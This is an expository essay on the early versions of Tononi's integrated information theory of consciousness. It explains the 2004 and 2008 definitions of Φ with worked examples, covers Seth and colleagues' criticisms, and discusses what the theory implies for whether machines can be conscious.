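# Early integrated information theory and conscious machines: from openness to denial

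## What is integrated information theory, and what ideas does it rest on?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published in 2004 and has revised several times since. Its central proposal is that consciousness is identical to integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Tononi writes the amount of integrated information as Φ (capital phi), though the 2008 papers also use φ (small phi). In principle, any physical system has a value of Φ, whether it is a brain, a light sensor or a computer.

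In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi concluded from the theory that it should be possible to build conscious artifacts. But in *Consciousness* (2014), he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, one of the theory's main advocates, wrote that a digital computer would "experience next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Digital computers here are conventional clocked machines, built from logic gates, that run stored programs.

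### Starting from experience

Tononi describes consciousness as "what abandons us every night when we fall into dreamless sleep", and he divides the problem of explaining it into two questions. One is about quantity, or the extent to which a system has experience. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it leaves consciousness largely intact, while widespread damage to the cortex abolishes it. Consciousness also fades in early dreamless sleep, when cortical neurons stay about as active as in quiet wakefulness, and during generalised seizures, when they fire harder and in synchrony. So the number of neurons and their level of activity are not enough to determine how conscious a brain is.

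The other question is why an experience has the quality it does, for example why seeing blue is fairly similar to seeing red and very different from hearing a trumpet. Tononi answers the question of quantity with Φ and the question of quality with the pattern of informational relations among the system's elements. Elements are basic units, such as neurons or logic gates, that each have a finite set of states.

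Tononi begins with features of experience that anyone can confirm in their own case. Each experience is one out of an enormous number that the person could have had. Each is also unified, so nobody can see the left half of a scene independently of the right half, or the colours apart from the shapes. Experience also has its own pace, since a sensory impression takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds to form. He then asks what a physical system must be like to have these features. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, defends this order with the pun "from matter, never mind", meaning that someone who starts with neurons or circuits will never derive the existence of experience from them.

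Versions of the theory from 2012 onwards state the features of experience as axioms and the matching physical requirements as postulates. The step from axioms to postulates deserves the most scrutiny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of the epiphenomenalist, who accepts that experiences exist and have causes but denies that they cause anything. That position is coherent, and it blocks the inference from "experience exists" to "whatever is conscious must have causal power over itself". Tononi treats the postulates as the best explanation of the axioms, which is weaker than a proof, so one can accept everything he says about what experience is like and still doubt that Φ measures it.

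### The photodiode and the camera

A person watches a screen switch on and off and says "light" or "dark" each time. Next to her, a photodiode, a simple light sensor, beeps when the screen lights up. Both tell the two conditions apart without error. Why does the person see light while the photodiode, presumably, sees nothing?

Tononi's answer depends on how many alternatives each of them rules out. The photodiode has two possible states, so being in one rules out one other, which gives 1 bit of information. The person has vastly more possible states. Suppose the screen showed, at random, every frame from every film that anyone has made or could make. Each frame would put her in a different state. When she sees plain light, her state therefore rules out all the others, whether or not she ever thinks of them. The amount of information doesn't depend on how complicated the scene looks.

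A large number of states is not enough for consciousness, though. The sensor of an idealised digital camera might contain one million photodiodes with two states each. It would have 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, or 1,000,000 bits, and it too would enter a different state for every film frame. Yet Tononi assumes that nobody would believe the camera is conscious. The difference is that its photodiodes do not influence one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if the chip were cut into a million separate photodiodes. Each photodiode has one bit of information, and none of that information is integrated.

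Surgeons have treated some patients by severing the corpus callosum, the bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Studies of these patients suggest that they have two separate streams of experience where there had been one. In the theory's terms, a single complex (a set of elements that counts as one subject of experience) has split into two.

The theory also uses the word "information" in an unusual sense. Engineers normally ask how much information a device stores or transmits for its user, and the camera does very well by that standard because its photographs inform whoever looks at them. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) instead ask how much information a system generates from its own perspective, through causal interactions among its elements. The camera as a whole generates none in this sense.

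Both thought experiments rely on intuition, and Tononi later gave up part of it. In 2015 he wrote that a single photodiode with a sensor and a memory element can have a minimum of experience. He also warned against making requirements out of hunches about which physical things are too simple or too scattered to be conscious. The warning seems to apply to the camera. The two cases clearly explain what Tononi means by information and by integration, but they are weak evidence that consciousness consists in the two together.

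### Bits, causes and wiring

The bit comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Entropy is the average uncertainty that disappears when one of several possible outcomes occurs:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes and yields 1 bit. A fair die has six and yields log₂ 6, which is about 2.59 bits. Uneven odds lower the figure: a loaded die that lands on six half the time, and on each other face one time in ten, yields only 2.16. Entropy is blind to integration, however. A million separate photodiodes and a single tightly interwoven system with the same number of equally likely states have exactly the same entropy, so the theory needs other tools.

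Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

Two coins tossed separately have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits jointly, so they share 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Two lamps controlled by one randomly flipped switch have 1 bit each but only 1 bit jointly, so they share 1 bit.

Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q:

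D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Tononi calls a probability distribution over a system's possible states a repertoire. The 2004 measure of consciousness uses mutual information between parts of a system, while the 2008 measure uses relative entropy between repertoires. Relative entropy is how far one distribution departs from another. For example, learning that a fair die has landed on an even number narrows six equally likely faces to three, a relative entropy of 1 bit.

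Neither quantity distinguishes causation from correlation. If the million-photodiode camera is pointed at a real landscape, neighbouring photodiodes will agree far more often than chance, because the same patch of sky lights them both. An observer who recorded their states would find plenty of mutual information between them, yet forcing one photodiode on does not change its neighbour. Tononi therefore perturbs a system instead of only observing it. In the 2004 procedure, he replaces the elements of one part with independent sources of random noise, so that the part produces every possible output pattern with equal probability, and then works out how varied a response this causes in the rest. Any information the two parts then share must come from causal influence. This is effective information, though the 2004 and 2008 papers define the term differently.

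An XOR gate, which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, illustrates the method. Setting the inputs to each of their four joint states in turn shows that the gate is off after two of them (both off, both on) and on after the other two. Finding the gate off therefore narrows the possible past input states from four to two, which is 1 bit of information as measured by relative entropy.

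Perturbing a system can also put it into states that it would never enter if left alone. On Tononi's account, consciousness depends on how the system's elements would respond, so a brain in which no neuron was firing would still be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on", if every neuron could respond in its own way.

The theory's results depend heavily on how a system is wired. In a feedforward system, each layer drives the next and nothing acts back on earlier layers. Such a network can find and recognise faces in images. In a recurrent system, the elements influence one another through loops, as areas of the cortex do through their reciprocal connections. In 2004 Tononi counted influence in either direction towards integration, and a one-way chain of four elements had a Φ of 10 bits. By 2014 Tononi and Koch were listing feedforward networks as not conscious at all, along with heaps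 of sand and groups of people.

### Material, function and causal organisation

Much of the confusion about IIT and machines comes from mixing up claims about what a system is made of, what it does, and how its parts act on one another.

Integrated information theory has never tied consciousness to a particular material. Tononi wrote in 2004 that any physical system has experience to the extent that it can integrate information, "irrespective of what it is made of". In 2015 he still held that a neuromorphic computer, whose physical components are silicon but connect and interact as neurons do, could in principle have experiences like ours.

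In Tononi's IIT, consciousness depends on physical causal organisation, meaning which physical elements influence which others, and in what way. This differs from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, other internal states and outputs. Computational functionalism implies that any machine running the right program would be conscious. Functionalists usually agree that the material is irrelevant, since many materials can run the same program. Readers may therefore easily take "the material doesn't matter" to mean that the program does, but IIT does not include that inference.

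Tononi's early illustration is a brain in which electrodes make every neuron fire exactly as it does in yours, but with all the synapses blocked. On his theory this brain is unconscious, because no neuron affects another. A 2015 example compares four elements, each connected to all the others, with two pairs that have no connection between them. In both systems all four elements switch on and off together, so a list of which elements are on and off would be identical. But provided that each set is integrated, the first system contains one consciousness and the second contains two.

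Both examples count against the view that consciousness depends on the pattern of activity alone. I doubt they are a problem for functionalists, who can also say that neurons with blocked synapses no longer perform their functions for one another.

The two views differ on simulated brains. A program that models a brain neuron by neuron contains a full description of which virtual neuron influences which, but the transistors that run it are wired quite differently. Computational functionalists judge whether the machine is conscious by its program, while Tononi judges by its transistors, so he and Koch attribute hardly any experience to it.

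Tononi has also rejected behaviour as the criterion for consciousness from the beginning. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious, though paralysis leaves them able to do little more than look upwards, and dreamers have vivid experiences while their bodies lie paralysed. But he granted in 2004 that varied behaviour is a reasonable sign of consciousness, because a system with many different responses usually has many internal states producing them.

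These cases establish that consciousness can exist without behaviour. With machines, the worry is that rich behaviour might exist without consciousness, and his early evidence for this was thinner. It came mainly from brain circuits that do sophisticated work outside awareness, such as the cerebellum, and from practised skills, which people perform faster and better as they become less aware of the details. A locked-in patient doesn't count against functionalism either, since the functionalist can point to the mental states still at work inside the paralysed body.

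### Versions of the theory

Different versions of the theory define Φ differently, so a value from one version cannot be compared with a value from another.

- 2004: *An information integration theory of consciousness* appeared in November. Φ here measures a system's capacity to integrate information, whatever state the system is in.
- 2008: Balduzzi and Tononi asked how much integrated information a system generates by entering one particular state.
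- 2012: Tononi (2012), in *Integrated information theory of consciousness*, an "updated account", moved from thought experiments to axioms about experience and postulates about physical systems.
- 2014 (IIT 3.0): Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, applied the postulates both to individual mechanisms and to whole systems of them.
- 2023 (IIT 4.0): Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, restated the theory as an account of "phenomenal existence in physical terms". Tononi is the last of its sixteen authors.

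Work on the theory continues. A 2025 preprint by Tononi and Melanie Boly presents IIT as a "consciousness-first approach to what exists".

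## How did the 2004 version measure consciousness?

Tononi's 2004 measure, Φ, is a calculation based on the argument about the camera. If a system can be cut into two parts that have no effect on each other, its Φ is zero. Otherwise, Φ is the amount of information that the parts can exchange across the cut where the link between them is weakest. Tononi and Sporns (2003) had already set out the calculation in *Measuring information integration* as a way of studying networks such as the brain. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi proposed that Φ is the quantity of consciousness.

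### The procedure

Tononi starts with a simplified system that has no outside inputs, much like a dreaming brain. Each element might stand for a small group of neurons in the cortex, and it moves between distinct levels of activity that last a few hundred milliseconds each. For any set of elements S, the calculation has five steps.

1. Cut S into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace the outputs of A with independent random noise, so that A sends out every possible pattern equally often. Then find the mutual information between this noise and the responses of B. This is the effective information from A to B: EI(A→B) = MI(A at maximum entropy; B).
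3. Do the same in reverse, with noise in place of B's outputs, and add the two results: EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).
4. Repeat this for every way of cutting S in two. Divide each total by the maximum entropy of A or of B, whichever is smaller. The cut with the lowest result is the minimum information partition, which Tononi also calls the "weakest link".
5. Φ of S is the effective information across that cut, without the division from step 4.

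Effective information is high when A has strong and specialised connections to B, so that different outputs from A produce different responses in B. It is low when A's outputs have little effect, or when they all have the same effect. In either direction, it cannot exceed the maximum entropy of the smaller part. Tononi also counts any influence A has on B through elements outside S.

The division in step 4 compensates for this upper limit. In a system of eight two-state elements, a cut that isolates one element can carry at most 1 bit in each direction, or 2 bits in total, while a cut into two halves of four can carry up to 8. *Measuring Integrated Information*, a later comparison of candidate measures, explains that a search for the lowest raw total would tend to pick uneven cuts because they can carry less information. With the division, the selected cut usually splits the system in half.

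The search grows quickly with the number of elements, from 7 possible cuts for a set of four to 127 for a set of eight. Tononi also repeats the search for every smaller set inside the system, which brings the total to 3,025 cuts for eight elements and about 1.7 billion for twenty. The exact calculation is infeasible for a brain, and Tononi expected that researchers would have to rely on approximations and informed guesses.

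### Two small examples

Neither of these examples comes from Tononi's paper, and the arithmetic is the present author's own application of his definition.

Take a sensor and a detector, each of which is either on or off. The detector copies the sensor's last state, and nothing runs back from the detector to the sensor. There is only one way to cut a pair. Put noise in place of the sensor's output, so that it is on half the time. The noise has 1 bit of entropy, the detector's response has 1 bit, and the two together also have 1 bit, because the response always matches the noise:

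EI(sensor→detector) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

Noise in the detector's output has no effect on the sensor, so the effective information in that direction is 0. The total is 1 + 0 = 1 bit, and the pair has a Φ of 1.

If the two elements copy each other, noise in either one produces a matching response in the other, so Φ is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. That is twice the Φ of the one-way pair, which was already above zero.

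### Finding the subjects

Φ is a property of a set of elements, and any system contains many overlapping sets. Tononi calculates Φ for all of them, from pairs up to the whole system, and then discards every set that lies inside a larger set with a higher Φ. The remaining sets with Φ above zero are complexes. Each complex is a subject of experience, and the one with the highest Φ is the main complex.

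Tononi gives the example of a system of four elements in which 1 and 2 influence each other, 3 and 4 influence each other, and nothing connects the two pairs. Dividing the system into {1, 3} and {2, 4} gives positive effective information because it splits both pairs. Dividing it between the pairs gives none, so the four elements together have a Φ of zero, as do any three of them. The system therefore contains two complexes, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and no larger subject that includes both.

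The rule for discarding sets removes a small set inside a larger one with a higher Φ, but it keeps a large set with a low Φ even when smaller sets inside it have a much higher Φ. One element can therefore belong to several overlapping complexes. Tononi accepted this for split-brain patients. In his model of a divided brain, each hemisphere forms a complex, and a third complex with a much lower Φ includes both hemispheres and a "subcortical" element that feeds them. He wrote that there is a sense in which the two hemispheres still form an integrated entity, though they share very little information. If each complex is a subject, the model contains three subjects, while the patient's doctors would count two. The later exclusion rule does not allow this kind of overlap.

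### The model networks

Tononi applied the procedure to small simulated networks, some of which he built to resemble parts of the brain. The elements in these simulations have a continuous range of activity, with very little background noise, so a single connection can carry many bits, whereas an on/off element could carry at most one. The values below can be compared with one another but not with those from the two small examples above.

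| Network | Φ |
|---|---|
| Four elements, with element 1 driving the other three | 10 bits |
| Four elements in a chain, 1→2→3→4 | 10 bits |
| Eight elements, with connections optimised for high Φ | 74 bits |
| The same amount of connection, spread evenly among the eight | 20 bits |
| The same amount of connection, arranged in four separate modules | 20 bits |
| Three modules of eight elements, barely connected to one another | 20 bits for each module, 5 bits for all 24 elements together |

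To produce the optimised network, Tononi started with random connection strengths and adjusted them to raise Φ. In networks of this type, each element connects to a different set of the others, which gives it a specialised role. Every element can also reach every other, so the network is integrated. Spreading the connections evenly removes the specialisation, because different outputs from one half then have much the same effect on the other half. Splitting the network into modules removes the integration. Either change lowers Φ from 74 bits to 20.

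Tononi argues that the cerebral cortex resembles the optimised network, while the cerebellum resembles the three modules because its distant patches interact little with one another. Adding more modules would add neurons without raising Φ, which would explain why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness despite its enormous number of neurons.

Tononi ran similar models of the pathways that carry signals into and out of the cortex. A cortex-like network had a Φ of 61 bits, and attaching three short input chains did not change this main complex. The chains and the main complex together formed a larger complex with a Φ of only 10 bits. On this account, activity in the retina affects what a person sees without being part of the experience. This fits the fact that people who lose their retinas as adults can still have vivid visual dreams.

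These models show that the theory can accommodate some puzzling facts about the brain, but they don't measure anything in a brain. Tononi knew which regions matter for consciousness before he designed the networks, and he built the cerebellum-like model with minimal connections between its modules, which led to its low value. A stronger test would start from the actual wiring of the two structures, but he acknowledged that their anatomy was not yet known well enough for this.

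### Why one-way networks had a Φ above zero

The first two networks in the table contain no loops. In the chain, element 1 influences 2, which influences 3, which influences 4. The chain's weakest link is the cut through the middle, between {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Noise in the first half affects the second half through the connection from 2 to 3, which carries 10 bits. Noise in the second half has no effect on the first. Tononi adds the values for the two directions, so the total is 10 + 0 = 10 bits.

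By the same reasoning, Φ is positive for any network whose elements are all linked, directly or indirectly, by connections that have some effect. Every cut severs at least one connection, and influence in a single direction is enough to make the sum positive. If Tononi had used the smaller of the two directions' values instead of their sum, both four-element networks would have had a Φ of zero, and so would the sensor and detector. Albantakis and colleagues do something similar in a later version of the theory. They calculate how much a cut reduces a system's power over its own past and over its own future, and take the smaller figure. One-way systems have had a Φ of zero since the 2014 version.

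This difference is large for machines, because engineers can build useful circuits without any loops, and under the 2004 measure such circuits had at least some Φ. When Tononi wrote in 2004 that it should be possible to construct conscious artifacts, he meant systems with a high Φ. His best-scoring networks had loops, but the definition did not require them.

### A capacity, whatever the state

None of the five steps uses the system's current activity. They replace that activity with noise, so the result depends only on how the elements would respond. Two elements that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits whether both are on or both are off, even if they stay off for a year. Φ in 2004 is therefore a capacity of the system, and the current state determines which experience the system has but not whether it has one.

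This explains why Tononi counted a silent but responsive brain as conscious, and a brain with blocked synapses as unconscious even if its neurons fire exactly as a normal brain's do. In the silent brain, noise in one half would still produce many different responses in the other, so Φ stays high. With the synapses blocked, noise in one half could not affect the other, so Φ is zero.

Tononi recognised that it sounds odd for something as vivid as experience to depend on what could happen. He compared Φ to mass, which one can describe as the resistance a body would offer if pushed, but which still has real effects. He also imagined a person who wakes from a coma for only one second. That person is conscious during that second, although the brain has time to go through at most a tiny fraction of its possible states.

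The capacity that Φ measures can still change from hour to hour. In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate about once a second between a phase in which they can fire and a silent phase. In the simulations Tononi describes, a sleeping network responded to every disturbance in the same way, while a waking network with the same anatomy responded differently to different disturbances. Φ would be much lower in the sleeping network. Tononi could therefore explain why consciousness fades in deep sleep without making it depend on which neurons are firing at a given instant.

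The claim that a silent brain could be conscious is harder to defend, since it is unclear how anyone could test it. Reporting or remembering the experience would require neurons to fire. In 2008 Tononi still held that silent elements contribute to consciousness, but he redefined Φ as something a system generates by entering a particular state. Researchers can still get one figure for a whole network by averaging over its states, as *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* does for simulated agents that adapt to their surroundings.

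### From quantity to quality

The two four-element networks have the same Φ, so on Tononi's account they have the same amount of consciousness. He thought their experiences would still differ in kind, and he used the values from step 2 to say how. For each complex, he listed the effective information in both directions across every cut, in a table he called the effective information matrix. Four elements have 7 cuts, so the table has 14 entries.

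When element 1 drives the other three, half of the entries are zero, because the part without element 1 has no influence on the rest. In the chain, only three entries are zero, also because of the direction of the connections. One entry in the chain, from {1, 3} to {2, 4}, is twice as large as any other because two connections run that way.

Tononi treats each element of a complex as one dimension of an abstract "qualia space". In his simplified picture, the elements are axes, and the effective information between them sets the angles between the axes. Each element's current activity is a coordinate on its axis, so an experience is a point in the space and a stream of experience is a path through it. In Tononi's account, two networks can be in the same state, with element 1 on and the others off, and still have different experiences, because different effective information between their elements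 gives their spaces different shapes.

In the brain, this means that groups of neurons for blue and for red should have more effective information between them than either has with groups for sound, which is why red is more like blue than like a trumpet. The theory also predicts the effects of rewiring. If surgeons changed the connections from the eye but left the main complex alone, stimulating the blue-selective neurons inside the complex would still produce an experience of blue. If they changed the connections inside the complex, the same neurons firing in the same way would produce a different experience. If they removed the other elements one by one, the blue would gradually lose its character, until the remaining circuit distinguished blue from other colours only as a photodiode does.

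Tononi's proposal about the quality of consciousness is much less developed than his measure of its quantity. He notes in an appendix that the table doesn't necessarily reveal how the space is organised. Working that out may not be easy, he adds, because the table is asymmetrical (influence from A to B can differ from influence from B to A) and includes relations among groups of elements as well as single ones. A table of this kind might capture which experiences are similar to which, and researchers could check this against people's judgements. But Tononi also claims that the structure is sufficient to specify what an experience is like, and no result from the networks supports this claim.

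### What Seth and colleagues found wrong with the measure

*Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* (Tononi, 2005) repeated the definition of Φ without any important change. *Theories and measures of consciousness* (Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2006) was the first thorough criticism. Seth's coauthors included Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who had written a book on consciousness with Tononi.

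The main example is a network in which every neuron sends a signal to every neuron, itself included. Neuron 1 sends +2 or −2, neuron 2 sends +4 or −4, neuron 3 sends +8 or −8, and the size keeps doubling with each further neuron. Each neuron adds up what it receives, and its next signal is positive if the sum is positive or zero, and negative otherwise. The last neuron's signal outweighs all the others combined, so every neuron takes its sign. With three neurons, the sum each one receives settles at +14 or −14 within two steps, so the network has two stable states, as a light switch does.

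Its Φ is 3 bits, however. When noise replaces the outputs of neurons 1 and 2, their signals can add up to −6, −2, 2 or 6. Each of these gives neuron 3 a different sum, so the effective information is 2 bits. Replacing neuron 3's output with noise gives 1 bit in the other direction, for a total of 3 bits. Every other cut also gives 3 bits. In general, a network of n neurons wired this way has a Φ of n bits. A network of a million neurons would have a Φ of a million bits and would still only settle into one of two states.

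This network responds differently to each pattern of noise, and a defender of the 2004 measure could cite this because Φ is about capacity. But the differences last only a single step. Each neuron passes on only the sign of its sum, so they vanish without affecting anything else.

Seth and colleagues then described the same network by each neuron's output, which is either + or −, instead of by its sum. The network behaves identically, but Φ is now at most 2 bits, however large the network. So Φ depends on which variables a researcher uses to describe the system, which it should not do if it is a basic quantity like mass. Other measures of complexity have the same weakness, as Seth and colleagues point out, but nobody had proposed them as measures of how much experience a system has.

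Tononi's rule was that the right grain is the one at which Φ is highest. He expected that in the brain this would mean groups of neurons and intervals of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Over a tenth of a millisecond, no signal would have time to cross the brain, so Φ would be zero. Seth and colleagues replied that nobody can apply the rule in practice if Φ has no upper limit. The network of neurons doesn't quite establish this, because at any fixed size one can compare the two descriptions and pick the higher value, even though that value is the absurd one.

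Their other example damages the rule more. Two oscillators with strong connections to each other fall into step, so each one's phase (its position in the cycle) fixes the other's. If the cycle is divided into 8 equal intervals, the phase carries 3 bits in each direction and Φ is 6. With 1,024 intervals, Φ is 20. Each doubling of the number of intervals adds 2 bits, and because the phase varies continuously, the number can be doubled without limit. No grain would therefore have the highest Φ, and two simple oscillators would have infinite consciousness. Tononi's simulated networks avoid this only because he added background noise, which limits how finely one element can respond to another. With less noise, their Φ would have been higher.

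Differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities, does not solve this problem because it depends on the units. An oscillator with a period of one second has a differential entropy of 0 bits with time in seconds and about 10 bits with time in milliseconds. If the period is half a second, the differential entropy with time in seconds is −1 bit. Step 4 of the procedure divides by the differential entropy, so a zero or negative value makes the search for the weakest link meaningless.

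Seth and colleagues also found that Tononi was inconsistent about when the noise enters. If one compares the noise in A with the state of B at the same moment, before the noise has had any effect, the two are independent and Φ is zero for every system that runs in discrete steps, including the sensor and detector above. Seth and colleagues therefore assumed, as the worked examples do, that the noise is compared with the response it causes.

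In 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi dealt with part of this by restricting the measure to systems with a finite number of states and discrete time steps, with the perturbation at one step and the outcome at the next. This settles the timing and removes the infinite values, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide a continuous process, such as an oscillation or a neuron's voltage, before the calculation.

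They also kept the division in step 4, which has another odd effect. A small increase in integration can cut Φ, the supposed amount of consciousness, almost in half. In a made-up example, four on/off elements have 1.6 bits across the weakest cut that isolates one element and 3.1 bits across the weakest cut into halves. Dividing by the capacity of the smaller part gives 1.6 / 1 = 1.6 and 3.1 / 2 = 1.55. The cut into halves has the lower result, so Φ is 3.1. If the halves become slightly better connected, at 3.3 bits, their result rises to 1.65. The cut that isolates one element now has the lower result, so Φ drops to 1.6.

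## What did the 2008 version change in the measure?

Under the 2004 definition, a system had a single value of Φ, whatever it was doing at the time. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (June 2008), Balduzzi and Tononi gave a system a separate value for each state it enters, so Φ could change from moment to moment while the wiring stayed the same. Tononi restated the measure that December in *Consciousness as Integrated Information*, a "provisional manifesto" in *Biological Bulletin*.

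The 2008 version also replaced mutual information with relative entropy, and it considers only causes. It starts from the state the system has just entered and works back to the states that could have produced it, whereas the 2004 procedure added up influence in both directions.

### Working back from a state

The systems in the 2008 papers consist of elements that are usually either on or off. Time passes in discrete steps, and each element's output depends only on the inputs it received one step earlier.

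Suppose such a system has just entered some state. If one knows nothing about its wiring, every earlier state is equally likely. Balduzzi and Tononi then put the system into each of these earlier states in turn and note which ones lead to the present state. Bayes' rule turns the results into a new repertoire, the probabilities of the various past states given the present one. Effective information is the relative entropy between this repertoire and the uniform one:

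ei = D(past states given the present state ‖ all past states equally likely)

For n on/off elements, this equals n bits minus the entropy of the new repertoire.

The paper's main example has three AND gates, each of which turns on if both of the others were on one step earlier. In the table, 110 means that gates 1 and 2 are on and gate 3 is off.

| Past state | Next state |
|---|---|
| 000, 100, 010 or 001 | 000 |
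| 110 | 001 |
| 101 | 010 |
| 011 | 100 |
| 111 | 111 |

If the gates are now in state 001, they must have been in state 110, one of eight possible past states, so the effective information is 3 bits. If they are in state 000, four past states remain possible, and the effective information is 1 bit. A gate that is on must have had both inputs on, while a gate that is off could have had any of the other three input combinations.

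A system generates no effective information if its elements turn on regardless of their inputs or turn on and off at random. In both cases, the present state is compatible with every past state.

Mutual information is always an average of values like these, so a measure of a single state has to use the values themselves, which are relative entropies. If all eight past states are equally likely, the gates end up in 000 half the time, generating 1 bit, and in one of the other states half the time, generating 3 bits. The average, 2 bits, is the mutual information between the past and present states.

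The calculation doesn't depend on what a state leads to. Gates in state 001 go to 000 at the next step and stay there, but this doesn't affect the 3 bits.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

Effective information doesn't show whether the system is integrated. To find Φ, Balduzzi and Tononi divide the system into parts and work out a repertoire of past states for each part alone, with noise in place of the signals it receives from the others. They multiply these repertoires together and measure how far the repertoire of the whole departs from the product:

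Φ = D(repertoire of the whole ‖ product of the parts' repertoires)

As in 2004, they take this value across the minimum information partition. For n on/off elements, Φ cannot exceed n bits.

Tononi's Manifesto applies this to a fragment of the digital camera, two photodiodes that each consist of a sensor and a detector. If both detectors are on, both sensors must have been on, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible past states and gives 2 bits of effective information. But the state of each photodiode alone is enough to determine the past state of its own sensor. Multiplying the two photodiodes' repertoires therefore gives the repertoire of the whole, so Φ is zero.

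As in 2004, the result depends on choosing the right cut. In an example from the June paper, the elements in each of two separate pairs copy each other, and the system generates 4 bits of effective information. A cut between the pairs loses none of this information, while a cut through both pairs loses all of it.

A single photodiode has integrated information. If its detector is on, the sensor was on, but the detector itself could have been on or off. That leaves two of the four possible past states, so the effective information is 1 bit. Once the sensor and detector are separated, neither gives any information about the past, so the whole bit comes from the two together and Φ is 1. In the June paper, Balduzzi and Tononi still presumed that the photodiode had no experience of light and dark. In the Manifesto, Tononi concluded that it has exactly 1 bit of consciousness.

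The 2004 definition already implied this, since it gave a one-way pair of elements the same value. Tononi could have avoided the result by setting a minimum level of Φ for consciousness, but he didn't. His original thought experiment used the photodiode as an example of a system that makes a distinction without any experience. If the result is accepted, the thought experiment can no longer show this, because the photodiode differs from a person only in degree.

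The Manifesto's example of a more integrated system is a network of four elements. It has 4 bits of effective information because its present state is compatible with just one of the 16 possible past states. The parts, taken separately, give that past state a combined probability of 1 in 4, so 2 of the 4 bits come from the connections between them, and Φ is 2 bits.

Inputs from outside a system also count as noise, but they can still contribute to its Φ a step later. In the June paper's sketch of the visual cortex, the state of the first row of elements depends entirely on outside signals, so it carries no information about the cortex's own past. The second row copies the first, so its state does carry information about the first row's state one step earlier.

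Epasto and Nardelli (2009), in *On a model for integrated information*, proved that a system has a Φ of zero if it consists of two parts that don't influence each other. The uncertainty about the past of the whole is then the sum of the uncertainties about the pasts of the parts, so the parts together generate as much information as the whole. They define Φ as the effective information of the whole minus that of the parts. This difference agrees with Balduzzi and Tononi's relative entropy on average but can differ from it in any particular state.

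A system with no separate parts can also have a Φ of zero. If three more elements copy the outputs of the three AND gates, the gates influence the copies, but the gates' current state, 001, is already enough to identify their past state. The copies therefore add no information, and the Φ of all six elements is zero. Under the 2004 definition, this system would have had a Φ above zero, because any effective connection across every cut was enough.

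Epasto and Nardelli also describe effective information as what an outside observer learns about a system's previous state by measuring its present one, and they suggest calling it "Galileian information". Balduzzi and Tononi insist that it exists for the system itself, without any observer. The formula is compatible with either description, so the claim that the information belongs to the system has to come from the theory's account of consciousness.

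### Finding the weakest cut

The 2004 version considered only cuts into two parts. Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 definition allows any number of parts, and also allows leaving the system whole and counting all of its effective information as the loss. To compare these options fairly, they divide the loss by the maximum entropy of the smallest part times the number of other parts, or by the system's own maximum entropy if it stays whole. As in 2004, they then pick the option with the lowest result, and Φ is its loss before the division.

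For the three AND gates in state 001, the definition gives the following figures.

| Division of the gates | Loss in bits | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 apart from gates 2 and 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Gate 2 apart from gates 1 and 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Gate 3 apart from gates 1 and 2 | 4.17 | 1 | 4.17 |
| Three separate gates | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No division | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, the state of gate 1 alone gives no information about its past, so the probability that it was on is 1/2. Gate 3 is on now, so gate 2 must have been on. Gate 2 is off now, so the probability that gate 3 was off is 2/3. The parts therefore give the true past state, 110, a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the loss is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

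The lowest result comes from leaving the system whole, so Φ is 3 bits, the value Balduzzi and Tononi report. With two-part cuts alone, Φ for the three gates would be 1.58 bits. For most of their other results, though, they consider only two-part cuts to save computing time. Twelve elements have 2,047 two-part cuts and more than 4.2 million divisions in total, and *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* identifies the growth in the number of divisions as a major numerical obstacle.

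Φ also depends on how the noise enters. When Balduzzi and Tononi replace a gate with noise, each of its outgoing connections carries its own random signal. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) use a simpler method, in which all the connections from the replaced gate carry the same random signal. They report that this does not affect the qualitative behaviour of the measure. For the three gates, however, it reduces the loss from removing gate 1 to exactly 1 bit, and Φ is then 1. The same gates in the same state can therefore have a Φ of 3, 1.58 or 1, depending on technical choices that have no obvious connection with experience.

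### How activity affects Φ

The AND gates have the highest Φ when one of them is on. In state 000 the effective information is only 1 bit, so Φ is 1. In state 111 it is 3 bits, because only 111 leads to 111. But gates 2 and 3 already reveal each other's past states, so separating gate 1 loses only 1 bit, and Φ is again 1.

Balduzzi and Tononi found the same pattern in four somewhat larger networks, in which an element turns on if at least two of its inputs are on. Φ was low when all the elements were off, zero when they were all on, and highest when only some were on. They compared the silent networks to deep anaesthesia and some comas, and the fully active ones to generalised seizures.

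In another simulation, an eight-element network alternated between low and high activity, much as the cortex does in deep sleep. Its elements occasionally turned on at random. Once activity began to spread, they rapidly turned one another on until nearly all were active, and then the network shut down. Over 120 time steps, Φ rose when a few elements were active and fell almost to zero at both extremes.

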